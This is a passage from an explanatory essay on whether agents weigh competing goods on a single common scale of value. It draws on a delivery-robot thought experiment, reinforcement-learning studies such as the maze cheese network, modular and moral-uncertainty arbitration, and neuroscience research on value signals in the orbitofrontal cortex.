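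An agent can also avoid the problem by leaving some pairs unranked, as Wentworth's committee of pizza buyers does. It can compare strengths as well as rankings, which means having a currency in at least the weak sense. Or its values may happen to rank the options in a pattern that lets majority voting work. Suppose the robot is choosing a speed. Protecting fragile goods favours going slowly, delivering parcels favours going fast, and conserving charge may favour a moderate speed because that is most efficient. The moderate speed then beats each of the others by two values to one. With an odd number of values, majority voting can't produce a circle as long as each value ranks one speed highest and ranks other speeds lower the further they are from it. So although the theorem shows that no local rule can work well in every possible situation, a robot may never meet the situations where its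 rule fails.

### Do people have a scale?

Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a universal scale doesn't exist, but they argue that several puzzling findings make more sense without one. In experiments by Deparis and colleagues, people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. When they could answer "cannot compare", they did so almost 20% of the time, in cases where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. This suggests that people have gaps in their preferences. It doesn't show how they choose when they have to, or whether those choices would fit stable rates.

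In another of their examples, the amount people pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. But having less money is also a good reason to pay less, just as a robot with a smaller battery should spend less charge per parcel. The finding counts against stable rates only if the sums were too small to change what money was worth to the people in the study.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron defends the idea of a common scale with an example of an easy choice. A pregnant woman has a dangerous brain infection, and treating it would raise her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, which suggests to Baron that she can weigh the infection against the risk. Walasek and Brown answer that rules without trade-offs, such as ignoring any risk below 1 in 10,000, can produce the same choice.

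A series of choices could settle this, though a single choice can't. If the woman weighs the two dangers, she should accept a higher risk of miscarriage when the infection is deadlier. If she follows a fixed cutoff, the highest risk she accepts will stay the same. An experimenter could test the robot the same way, by varying how much charge is at stake and seeing whether the risk of breakage it accepts changes.

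### Choices that only look inconsistent

Natural selection works on a single quantity, inclusive fitness, which is roughly the number of genetically related offspring an organism leaves, weighted by how closely related they are. But an animal need not represent that quantity or use it as a common scale of value, just as an AI system trained on reward need not represent reward. Walasek and Brown suggest that evolution may have given people a liking for symmetrical faces and for high-calorie drinks without giving them any way to trade one for the other.

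They allow for exceptions, such as when an animal compares the energy in a piece of food with the energy it would use to reach it, since both are in calories. They assume such cases are rare in everyday human choices. Such cases may be more common for a delivery robot, which spends charge on almost everything it does.

Some biologists have argued that natural selection can favour choices that look irrational. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston modelled animals that maximise their rate of food gain. They reported in 2014 that such an animal can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that its choices can change when an extra option appears. This can happen because the food in view gives clues about the food that will be available soon.

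For example, an animal might choose between a large item that gives 20 units of energy but takes ten minutes to eat, and a small one that gives 8 units and takes two minutes. Eating the small item leaves eight minutes to look for more food. In a poor area, where the animal can expect 1 unit a minute, the small item brings 8 + 8 = 16 units over the ten minutes, so the large item is better. In a rich area, where it can expect 2 units a minute, the small item brings 8 + 16 = 24 units, so the small item is better.

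Suppose a third kind of food gives 9 units in five minutes and grows only in rich areas. Over ten minutes it brings 9 + 10 = 19 units, so the animal never eats it. But seeing it makes the animal switch from the large item to the small one. An observer who recorded only the choices would see an irrelevant option reversing a preference. This looks like a fault by Arrow's standards, even though the animal has gained as much energy as it could.

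In this example, the best choices all follow from one scale, energy gained over ten minutes. An animal could make them by estimating that energy, or by a simple habit of preferring small items whenever the third food is nearby. Such models show that seemingly inconsistent choices can be efficient. They don't show that an animal does better without a common currency, and they make it harder to tell from behaviour whether it has one.

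### When the loss is small

A local rule's average loss depends on how often it goes wrong and how much is at stake each time. If the robot wastes 5 points of charge in one conflict per 1,000 episodes, it loses an average of 0.005 points per episode. That is a weak training signal, though how weak depends on how the training works. Suppose episode scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. Trainers comparing average scores would need about 32 million episodes per robot to tell a robot that makes this mistake from one that doesn't. If they compared only episodes that contain the conflict, 32 per robot would be enough, and each robot would encounter that many in about 32,000 episodes.

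Gradient descent is closer to comparing the conflicts alone. It adjusts the network after particular episodes, and a network that can detect the conflict can learn to respond to it differently. But the other 999 episodes change the same weights and may undo that learning.

Rare, small losses may also give an agent little reason to reform itself. The commenter who proposed adding up utility functions doubted that an agent with several values would want to replace them with a simpler value that generates them all. The agent might use the simpler value for quick calculations, but it would keep checking the results against its existing values. *Value systematization* notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematise their taste in food, although many systematise their moral views. Training can also make values narrower and more local, as well as more general, and Ngo calls this narrowing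 value concretization. For example, if an AI system that values acquiring resources is trained further in settings where money is the only resource, it may come to value only acquiring money, provided that value is simpler to represent.

People seem to get by with local rules much of the time. Walasek and Brown suggest that in daily life it is usually clear which value matters, so conflicts without a clear standard are fairly uncommon. They also cite a 2016 review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, which found little evidence that incoherent choices harm people's wealth, health or happiness. That is some reason to think the losses are usually small, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times a day, or that faces someone trying to exploit it.

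If a conflict comes up often enough in training, the robot can also learn the right exception for it. It then needs no general scale, as long as the conflict doesn't share a budget with others.

Losses from local rules add up when conflicts keep drawing on the same limited resource. If the robot wastes 5 points of charge in one episode out of five, it loses 1 point per episode on average, 200 times as much as in the rare case. Correcting each rule separately may not be enough, because a new district or a smaller battery can make every cutoff wrong at once. A single exchange rate would let the robot adjust all the cutoffs together.

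Local tie-breaking rules can fail in a different way when plans are long. Suppose the robot's charger and its customer are in opposite directions, and the robot always follows its strongest active value. It sets off to charge, but as the deadline approaches, its parcel value becomes stronger and it turns round. The trip uses up charge, so its charge value becomes stronger and it turns round again. Each turn follows the rule, but the robot may reach neither place, which is worse for both values than completing either trip.

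The robot can avoid this without a common currency if it sticks to a plan until another value becomes much stronger. But it still needs a way to pick a good plan. A fixed priority among its values can do that when one value clearly matters most. When several plans each serve a mixture of values over many steps, a robot using a fixed priority will often reject a plan that is slightly worse for the top value but much better for all the others.

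Rare conflicts can matter too, if the stakes are high enough. A mistake that loses 5,000 points once in 1,000 episodes lowers the average score by 5 points per episode, but a training run of 500 episodes has about a 61% chance of never including it. The robot then has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. A common scale will help if the robot has already learned the relevant exchange rates from other conflicts. If it hasn't, the rate it applies will be arbitrary, and a fixed priority for avoiding the worst outcome may be the better guess.

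## What happens when reinforcement-learning agents have several goals?

Researchers can study value conflicts directly in small trained agents. They can put the same agent through thousands of conflicts, count how often it makes each choice, and edit its network.

### Cheese or corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, which it saw as small colour pictures. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, and the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used a version of this task to test how many exceptions training needs.

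Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, put the cheese elsewhere and observed the trained network. Turner, who co-developed shard theory, supervised the work. In some mazes the network went to the cheese, in others it headed for the top-right corner instead, and in a few it reached neither.

To find out what made the difference, they examined 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner part ways. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A formula using three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held back from the fitting:

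- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The network was less likely to go for the cheese as each of the three distances increased. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner reduced prediction accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either one of the other two reduced it by less than one percentage point.

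When the number of steps to the cheese was held equal, the network still tended to prefer cheese that was closer in a straight line. This is surprising because only the number of steps affects how long the trip takes. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. The effect of straight-line distance is less certain than the others. Across 13 networks trained with top-right blocks of different sizes, more steps always made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but greater straight-line distance did so in only nine.

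Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through its computation, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, high values followed the cheese's position. The researchers replaced these 11 grids with the same grids from a run on another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The grids therefore seem to carry mainly the location of the cheese, though not only that.

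Raising one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

A third kind of edit used a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's internal activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved exactly as if someone had hidden the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. A similar vector for the corner drew the network there when added but had no effect when subtracted. Mini and colleagues suspect that the corner vector raises the priority of going to the corner. The cheese vector seems to affect whether the network detects the cheese, rather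 than how heavily it weighs the cheese against the corner.

### A trade-off or a switch?

The distance formula gives the log-odds of the agent going to the cheese rather than the corner as a constant minus a weighted sum of the three distances. Two different mechanisms could produce that pattern. The network might weigh the cheese against the corner, with cheese counting for less when it is further away. Or the agent might go to the corner by default, with nearby cheese triggering a cheese-seeking habit at a somewhat random switching point.

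Varying the distance to the corner would help show whether the network trades one goal against the other or has a switch between them. If it trades them, it should go further for cheese when the corner is further away. If it has a switch, the furthest it will go for cheese should stay the same. In the data, the distance from the decision square to the corner was useless as a predictor by itself, with an accuracy of about 71%. That fits a switch slightly better, but the evidence is weak because distance could affect the choice without improving the predictions. For example, if a more distant corner raised the chance of choosing cheese from 60% to 80%, the best guess would still be "cheese" every time.

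With either mechanism, the network lacks a common currency in the behavioural sense. Cheese ten steps away earns the same reward whether it is just behind a wall or at the end of a long corridor, but the network is more likely to go for it when it is behind the wall. The network also favours cheese near the corner, where the cheese always was during training.

Additive consistency can't help here, because it needs at least three goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on many more. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on two in sequence. No training maze contained two objects. They then gave every agent 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object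 it reached first.

For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and treated the difference between two scores as the log-odds of choosing one object over the other, so the scores satisfy additive consistency by construction. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often, although nothing in training had required the agents to rank the objects.

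This is better evidence for a ranking than for a scale, because a prediction only had to get the direction right to count as correct. An agent with margins of 2, 1 and 1 would violate additive consistency and still pass. The objects were also very similar, so an agent that went for whatever looked most like its old target would produce a tidy ranking without weighing different goods. Parcels, charge and unbroken glass can't be compared by resemblance.

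For agents trained in two stages, reversing the stages could change the final scores considerably. These agents still valued features of their first target, even when the second stage did not reward those features. If both targets were red, for example, the second stage strengthened the value of red, and the agent learned to value the new shape less than it otherwise would have. An agent's choices may fit one scale fairly well even though the rates on that scale depend partly on what it happened to learn first.

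### Modules with separate rewards

Engineers can also build an agent with separate values on purpose. In modular reinforcement learning, each module learns about one goal from its own reward, and an arbitrator combines the modules' preferences into a single action. Module *i* estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total reward of its own kind that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two kinds of arbitrator. Hard selection puts one module in charge at each step, while soft selection gives every module some weight. Most methods take the soft approach and choose the action with the highest sum:

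a* = argmax Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

The delivery robot might use this rule with one module for parcels and another for glass:

| Route | Parcel module | Glass module | Sum | Sum if glass rewards are 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbled | 8 | −5 | 3 | −42 |
| Smooth | 3 | −1 | 2 | −7 |

The robot takes the cobbled route with the original rewards and the smooth route with the larger rewards. The glass module prefers the smooth route in both cases, so a programmer who tested only that module would see no difference.

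Adding Q-values gives the robot a common currency. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that if each module learns from the actions the whole agent takes, the summed modules are equivalent to one learner trained on the sum of the rewards. A module that instead learns as if it will control every later action overestimates the value of its best plans. The parcel module, for instance, would value a route as if the robot never had to stop and charge. According to *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), robot builders usually combine all the reward terms into one number before training and ignore possible conflicts between them.

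In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) considered modules whose rewards have no common scale. They proved that with three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all the conditions of Arrow's theorem, with modules in place of voters, and still make the same choices when someone rescales one module's values. Adding Q-values fails the rescaling condition, as the table shows. An arbitrator that meets this condition can't compare the sizes of different modules' preferences.

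Bhat and colleagues proposed dropping Arrow's condition against dictators and using a "benevolent dictator", a module that decides which of the other modules to follow. They did not say how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a method, Arbi-Q, in which the deciding module learns from its own reward.

The researchers tested Arbi-Q on a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The food module gains 1 for each meal and loses 0.1 on each step without one. The wolf module loses 1 when the wolf catches the rabbit and gains 0.1 on each safe step. With these rewards, Arbi-Q scored about as well as adding the modules' Q-values. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the rabbit that added Q-values settled at a lower score, but the one that used Arbi-Q did as well as before.

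Arbi-Q still relies on a common scale, which comes from the arbitrator's reward. The arbitrator receives 1 when the rabbit eats, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 when the wolf eats the rabbit, which then reappears elsewhere. One meal therefore exactly makes up for being eaten once, because together they give a reward of 1, the same as two safe steps without food. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that this reward encodes the trade-offs between the modules.

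They also scored both methods with the same numbers. Arbi-Q had trained on the exchange rate used in the test, whereas the summing method used whatever rate its modules' rewards implied. A rabbit whose wolf rewards are ten times larger gives up more food for safety, which is consistent with its own values but lowers its score.

Arbi-Q lets programmers reuse modules without adjusting their rewards, as long as someone writes one more reward that covers them all. But the agent always takes the action ranked highest by the chosen module, so it can't choose a compromise that isn't top-ranked by any module. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, later addressed mismatched reward scales for modules that use deep networks.

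### Votes between moral theories

When nobody knows how two rewards compare, a designer could give each the same influence. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried this with agents that are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has its own reward and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. In their experiments, a utilitarian theory counts all harm, while a deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes.

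In "Nash voting", each moral theory gets an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions, and the agent multiplies those votes by its credence in the theory. The theories learn to vote by competing with each other. In a version of the trolley problem, the agent can let the trolley hit a crowd, divert it into two people, or push a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism prefers pushing the man and deontology prefers doing nothing. Diverting the trolley is a fair compromise, but Nash voting almost never chose it, because each theory put all its votes behind the action it preferred or against the one its rival preferred, and the theory with the higher credence won.

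"Variance voting" doesn't let theories vote tactically. It takes each theory's values for the actions, subtracts their average and divides by their typical spread, so that no theory gains influence by using bigger numbers. If the crowd has ten people, the two theories have equal credence and the agent never faces any other dilemma, the calculation is:

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Sum after standardising |
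|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.55 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.97 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.43 |

The agent now picks the compromise, but options that neither theory would ever choose can still affect the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, to a simpler dilemma with one person on the side track. With ten people in the crowd and no other dilemmas, the agent diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50% when doomsday is impossible, or above about 77% when it is possible. The extra option greatly widens the spread of utilitarian values, which makes the difference between one death and ten small by comparison.

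Once the spreads settle, variance voting amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the theories' rewards, where each weight is the credence divided by the spread. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this is equivalent to training on a single combined reward. So a method for rewards with no common scale creates one, and the exchange rate depends on which situations the agent meets. If it often faces huge utilitarian stakes, the utilitarian spread will grow and each individual harm will count for less.

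Nash voting sets no fixed rate of that kind, but its vote budgets can connect separate decisions. When each episode had one dilemma, the theories used all their votes however little was at stake. When two dilemmas shared a budget, the theories learned to save votes for the second if the stakes in the first were low. Like charge in the robot's battery, votes used on one dilemma were no longer available for the other.

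### Four bodily needs

An agent might also do better with separate rewards even when a single scale is available. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. The agent had four internal levels, like an animal's levels of water and sugar. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5, dropped slightly at every step and rose when the agent stood near the matching resource. Staying in one corner therefore raised one level while the other three fell.

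The researchers compared two agents with about 1.09 million parameters each. One learned from a single reward for bringing all four levels closer to their targets. The other had a module for each need, each with its own reward, and chose the action with the highest total Q-value across its modules. Both agents ran for 30,000 steps, and the main measure was the average distance between their levels and the targets over the last 15,000.

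Reinforcement-learning agents usually need an early period of mostly random actions to avoid settling for the first decent strategy they find. The single-reward agent improved as this period grew longer. The modular agent needed almost no random actions to match or beat the best single-reward agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that its modules help each other explore, because when one module determines the agent's action, the others gain experience of places their own choices would not have led to.

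In another test, the researchers held one level at 20 for the second half. The modular agent kept the other three levels near their targets. The single-reward agent's levels moved away from their targets and did not clearly recover.

The formula for the single reward may explain much of that failure. It calculates total need as the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four gaps, so when one gap is very large, closing the others barely changes the total. If the other three levels are each 1 away from their targets, correcting one of them gives a reward of about 0.32 when the fourth level is on target, but only 0.002 when the fourth level is stuck at 20. In the modular agent, the same correction gives its module a reward of 1 in both cases. A single reward based on the sum of the squared gaps would do the same, so the result doesn't count against single rewards in general.

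The experiment also doesn't count against a common currency. The modular agent adds up its Q-values, which is reasonable because all four needs have the same target, starting level and rate of decline. Its advantage comes from learning about each need separately, not from having needs it can't compare.

The fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (PNAS, 2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents coped better when the environment changed and when the number of needs grew. The study attributes this to their built-in exploration and more efficient internal representations.

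Splitting the learning among several learners can help even if an agent has only one value. Shtossel and Kaminka (2026) gave simple foraging robots a separate learner for each direction in which they can sense obstacles, in *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*. If a robot senses whether each of 24 surrounding squares is occupied, a learner that treats every combination separately has to handle 16,777,216 of them, but 24 separate learners need only 48 entries in total. All the learners in a robot share one reward, so their values never conflict. Together, the separate learners performed about as well as a learner that used the full set of combinations.

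Separate learning also seems to help language models with conflicting goals. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trained a model with a separate output layer for each objective. On examples where helpfulness and honesty favoured different answers, this model did better than one with a single output layer for both, which got much worse, especially at honesty. Users of the model with separate layers can shift the balance between objectives when they run it, so the exchange rate doesn't have to be set during training.

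A stronger objection to a single scale is that some needs have limits beyond which an animal dies. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a fixed formula can turn many needs into one number. But it argues that keeping the body within survivable limits means meeting a minimum, not maximising a total, and that no reward maximised on average can represent such a goal. That claim is too strong if only survival matters, since an agent that earns 1 for surviving and 0 for dying maximises its chance of survival by maximising its average reward. The argument works better for an agent that must keep its risk of death below a fixed limit and, within that limit, get as much food as it can. No weighted sum of survival and food ranks every policy that way.

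## Do brains weigh different goods on one scale?

Programmers set the rates at which a modular agent trades food against safety. People choose between goods as different as food and friendship every day, though nobody programmed an exchange rate between them into the human brain. Some human values are innate and others are learned, so brains show how a partly learned system can choose between very different goods.

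Neuroscientists have their own argument for a common currency. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) gives a standard version. It argues that choices can be internally consistent only if a single scale of value lies behind them, so we should expect to find such a scale somewhere in the nervous system. But this infers a mechanism from behaviour, and an agent can behave consistently without an inner scale, like the robot that kept its list of actions and deleted its exchange rates.

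Some theorists go further and hold that options need a common scale to compete at all. Spurrett argues that this stronger claim is false. In his simple counterexample, a hormone stops a sea slug from eating its own eggs without any comparison of options. *The root of all value* (2014), a blog post about research on the common currency, also expresses doubt that the theoretical argument is decisive, but presents it as a good reason to look for a scale in the brain.

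### Crackers and dollars

In *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2011), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher looked for a single scale. They asked hungry and thirsty volunteers to choose between sure and risky rewards of money, food and water. Some choices involved only one kind of reward, such as a little water for certain or a chance of more, and showed how much each person valued different amounts and risks. Other choices mixed two kinds, such as money or a chance of food, and showed the rate at which each person would trade one for the other.

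The mixed choices matter because a brain region could respond to both food and money without putting them on one scale. Suppose a volunteer's choices imply that five crackers are worth a dollar. A region that uses a common scale should respond equally to five crackers and to a dollar, while a region that only responds more to larger rewards of either kind might respond differently to the two.

In a later session, the volunteers made more single-reward choices in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex followed the value of money, and activity around the hypothalamus followed the value of food. In part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area behind the forehead, activity followed both, on the scale that the mixed choices implied. Each choice in the scanner involved only food or only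 money, so the match can't simply be a by-product of comparing the two.

Exchange rates should change with need, as a point of charge is worth more to the robot when its battery is low. *State Dependent Valuation*, a later study by Levy, Glimcher and a colleague, compared people's choices when they were hungry or thirsty with their choices when they were sated. When sated, more of them took a sure 50 cents every time over a chance of food or water, while more gambled every time when deprived. People who never vary their choice reveal only a limit on their exchange rate, so the experiment can't measure how far their rates moved.

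*The root of all value*, a 2012 review by Levy and Glimcher, plotted the point of strongest value-related activity from each of thirteen fMRI studies on one map of the brain. The points clustered in the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), although the rewards ranged from drinks to reputation and attractive faces. But according to the review, only two studies had tested whether activity matched the rate at which people traded one reward for another. One used food and money, and the other used money and time spent looking at attractive faces. Every study in the review included money. Even Walasek and Brown, who doubt that people have a universal scale, accept that activity in this area tracks how people trade money against faces.

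Overlapping activity may also reflect how much something matters instead of how good it is. A large prize and a severe punishment both grab attention, but the punishment has negative value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) points out that even the stronger studies of patterns in vmPFC activity had used only rewards, so they couldn't separate value from importance. The 2017 study also included punishments, and it found signals of value across the brain after controlling for importance.

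### Neurons that follow the value of juice

An fMRI scan averages over many neurons, but an electrode can record just one. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys as they chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Attention, shoppers* (2006), the researchers found a population of neurons that encoded the value of different juices on a common scale.

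Later work from this research programme distinguishes three groups of neurons. "Offer value" cells follow the value of one of the juices on offer. "Chosen juice" cells respond to which juice the monkey picks. "Chosen value" cells follow the value of the monkey's choice, whichever juice it is, so in the example they should respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple. These cells look most like a common currency.

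Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then tested whether a neuron's response to one good depends on the alternative. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) uses a restaurant menu to explain that some neurons respond to steak the same way whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. This would help explain transitivity, which means that someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon also prefers lobster to salmon. If each dish has a fixed number, these responses could also produce additive consistency, which is stricter than transitivity.

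However, the neurons do adjust to the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that the firing rate of offer value cells rises linearly with value, but less steeply when the range is wider. Suppose the cells for each juice can raise their firing rate by at most 20 spikes a second, grape offers are worth between 0 and 4 units, and apple offers are worth between 0 and 8. The best offer of each juice then adds 20 spikes a second, though the apple offer is worth twice as much. If the brain compared these rates directly, the range of offers would distort its choices, much as an irrelevant "doomsday" action distorted variance voting. But changing the range didn't change the monkeys' preferences, so a later stage of the decision must correct for the adjustment.

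All these recordings show only correlations, so the neurons might reflect a decision that other parts of the brain make. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) provides better evidence that the neurons help make the decision. Weak electrical stimulation of the OFC disrupted the monkeys' comparison of two juices but did not change how much they valued either one.

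### What else could the neurons be tracking?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that brain activity correlates with value but doubt that this activity represents a common currency. They define value strictly, as a number for an item's worth in itself, on a scale that covers every kind of good. Many other things correlate with value in this sense, including attention, arousal and the vigour of a movement.

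A neuron's response may also depend on the identity of a juice instead of its value. In many experiments, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. If a neuron responded to three juices at random levels, those levels would rise or fall in order of value one time in three. Juice identity is a less convincing explanation when an experiment also varies the amount of each juice and a neuron's firing still rises steadily with value.

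Another problem is that many neurons do respond to the alternatives. In an early study, neurons fired weakly for juice B when the alternative was a better juice, and strongly when it was a worse one. Hayden and Niv think most findings are like this, and that neurons that don't respond to the alternative are exceptions. A signal that reflects only how much better one option is than another is the result of a comparison, so it can't be the common scale the brain used to make that comparison. It might still help drive the choice, which would give the brain a common currency in the weak sense.

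They propose a more demanding test. If neurons represent value, they should respond the same way to two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice as to one picture that promises 0.2 ml. As of 2021, they knew of no one who had tested this. The response also shouldn't change when researchers make a monkey or person prefer something without making it more valuable, for example by showing it more often. But OFC activity does change with such preferences. That is a problem for a theory of what goods are worth, but less so for a theory of what drives choice, since the brain could still settle conflicts using a number that followed every shift in preference.

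Experiments with mixed rewards come closer to the first test. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys chose between two bundles, each containing two different rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, they tired of one reward faster than the other, and both their choices and the responses of OFC neurons changed accordingly. Brain scans of people have also shown similar activity for bundles they liked equally, even when the contents differed, and different activity for better and worse bundles. The identity of the rewards alone can't easily explain these results, though attention could still contribute.

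### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv also offer an alternative explanation of how brains choose. In actor-critic learning, the critic's estimates train an actor, which chooses actions. The basal ganglia, a group of brain structures, may learn in a similar way. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always choosing the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It has learned an optimal policy, but its weights don't show that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

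Such a learner can choose badly between options it learned about separately, as an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015), which Hayden and Niv cite, shows. People learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When then offered options from different pairs, they tended to choose the better option from the punishment pair over the worse option from the reward pair, although the first could only lose and the second could only win.

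If the less rewarding option won a point 25% of the time and the less punishing one lost a point 25% of the time, the people who chose the less punishing one would give up half a point on average. They seem to have learned that the less punishing option was the better of its pair and the less rewarding option was the worse of its pair, then relied on those judgements when comparing the two options with each other, where they no longer applied. A brain that assigned values relative to each pair would make the same mistake. The result is therefore evidence against a scale that stays fixed across contexts, but not necessarily against the idea that brains assign values at all.

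Honeybees show how a group can make a good choice without any member working out what each option is worth. Possible nest sites differ on about 20 features, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators. A scout checks only three or four of these, not very accurately, then signals to the swarm how good the site seems. Sites compete for supporters, and early support attracts more. An observer would find that the signals correlated with a site's quality, but no scout has combined all 20 features into one number. The swarm does have a common currency in the weak sense, since the number of supporters decides the result.

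### Accepting or rejecting one option at a time

Many models of choice assume that separate groups of neurons represent the options and compete with each other. These models are hard to apply to a choice among dozens of cereals in a supermarket, because each cereal would need its own group of neurons, and a new cereal would need new wiring. Hayden has helped develop a different model, in which the brain attends to one option at a time and decides whether to accept or reject it. Animals looking for food often face this kind of decision, since they usually come across one item at a time.

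In this model, the same neurons respond to whichever option has the animal's attention. If the animal looks at an apple and then an orange, the neurons' response to the orange is weaker if the apple was good. The simplest version of the calculation is

r = αV₂ / (1 + βV₁)

Here r is a neuron's firing rate, V₁ and V₂ are the values of the first and second options, and α and β are positive numbers that differ between neurons. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, an orange worth 6 produces a response of 5 after an apple worth 4, but about 4.3 after an apple worth 8. The brain can approximate the difference in value between the two options by combining the responses of neurons with different α and β. The animal accepts an option once the activity for the corresponding action crosses a threshold, so no separate set of neurons has to compare the options.

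The model still uses a number for each option, although its developers say this number could be any signal that favours choosing the option the animal is attending to. The model removes the need to hold the values of all the options side by side. The decision also depends on the value of rejecting an option, which includes the chance of finding something better. If an animal misjudges this value, it could accept a poor meal in one place and reject a better one in another.

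### Choosing between systems

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, the psychiatrist and philosopher Chandra Sripada (2026) defends the common currency against these and other criticisms. He reviews evidence from reinforcement learning, brain scans and models of choice, then adds what he calls the "How else?" argument. He argues that without a common scale, an agent needs a great many rules for trading one good against another, and has to revise them whenever a good changes. If one of ten foods makes someone ill, they can lower one number if they keep a value for each food, but they must revise nine rules if they keep a rule for each pair. This is an argument from efficiency, like the one about 45 rules and nine weights, and it doesn't show that a common scale is the only possible method.

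Sripada answers Hayden and Niv's point about actors by distinguishing learning from deciding. An actor may not use values when it chooses, but it was trained with a reward signal that put food, safety and everything else on one scale. He concludes that all reinforcement-learning methods use a common currency, though some use it only during learning. This is true almost by definition, since standard reinforcement learning relies on a single reward signal, and it helps little with conflicts that never came up in training. The delivery robot, for example, also learned from a single reward signal, but its training never compared parcels with glass.

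Sripada accepts that different systems in the brain may produce results that can't be compared directly. For example, a planning system might give option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a habit favors B without assigning values. He suggests that the brain can choose which system to follow based on how accurate and fast each has been and how much effort it took. If planning is right 90% of the time and habit 80%, and a right choice is worth 10 units, planning brings 9 units on average and habit 8. If planning also takes effort worth 2 units, its total falls to 7 and habit is the better choice. But if a right choice is worth 100 units, planning is better, with 88 units to habit's 80.

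This explanation predicts that higher stakes will favour planning only when planning is more accurate. Sripada cites experiments in which people behave this way. Arbi-Q, the method that chose which of the simulated rabbit's modules to follow, works on a similar principle. But a scale for comparing systems doesn't guarantee stable exchange rates between goods. A person might follow habit when little is at stake and planning when a lot is, and habit and planning could trade time against money at different rates.

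Sripada gives a similar account of mental shortcuts such as checking cues in order. He concedes that someone using a shortcut doesn't choose directly by overall value, but argues that people learn which shortcuts are worth using in which situations. Some experiments support this over simpler explanations, though he says the evidence is not decisive.

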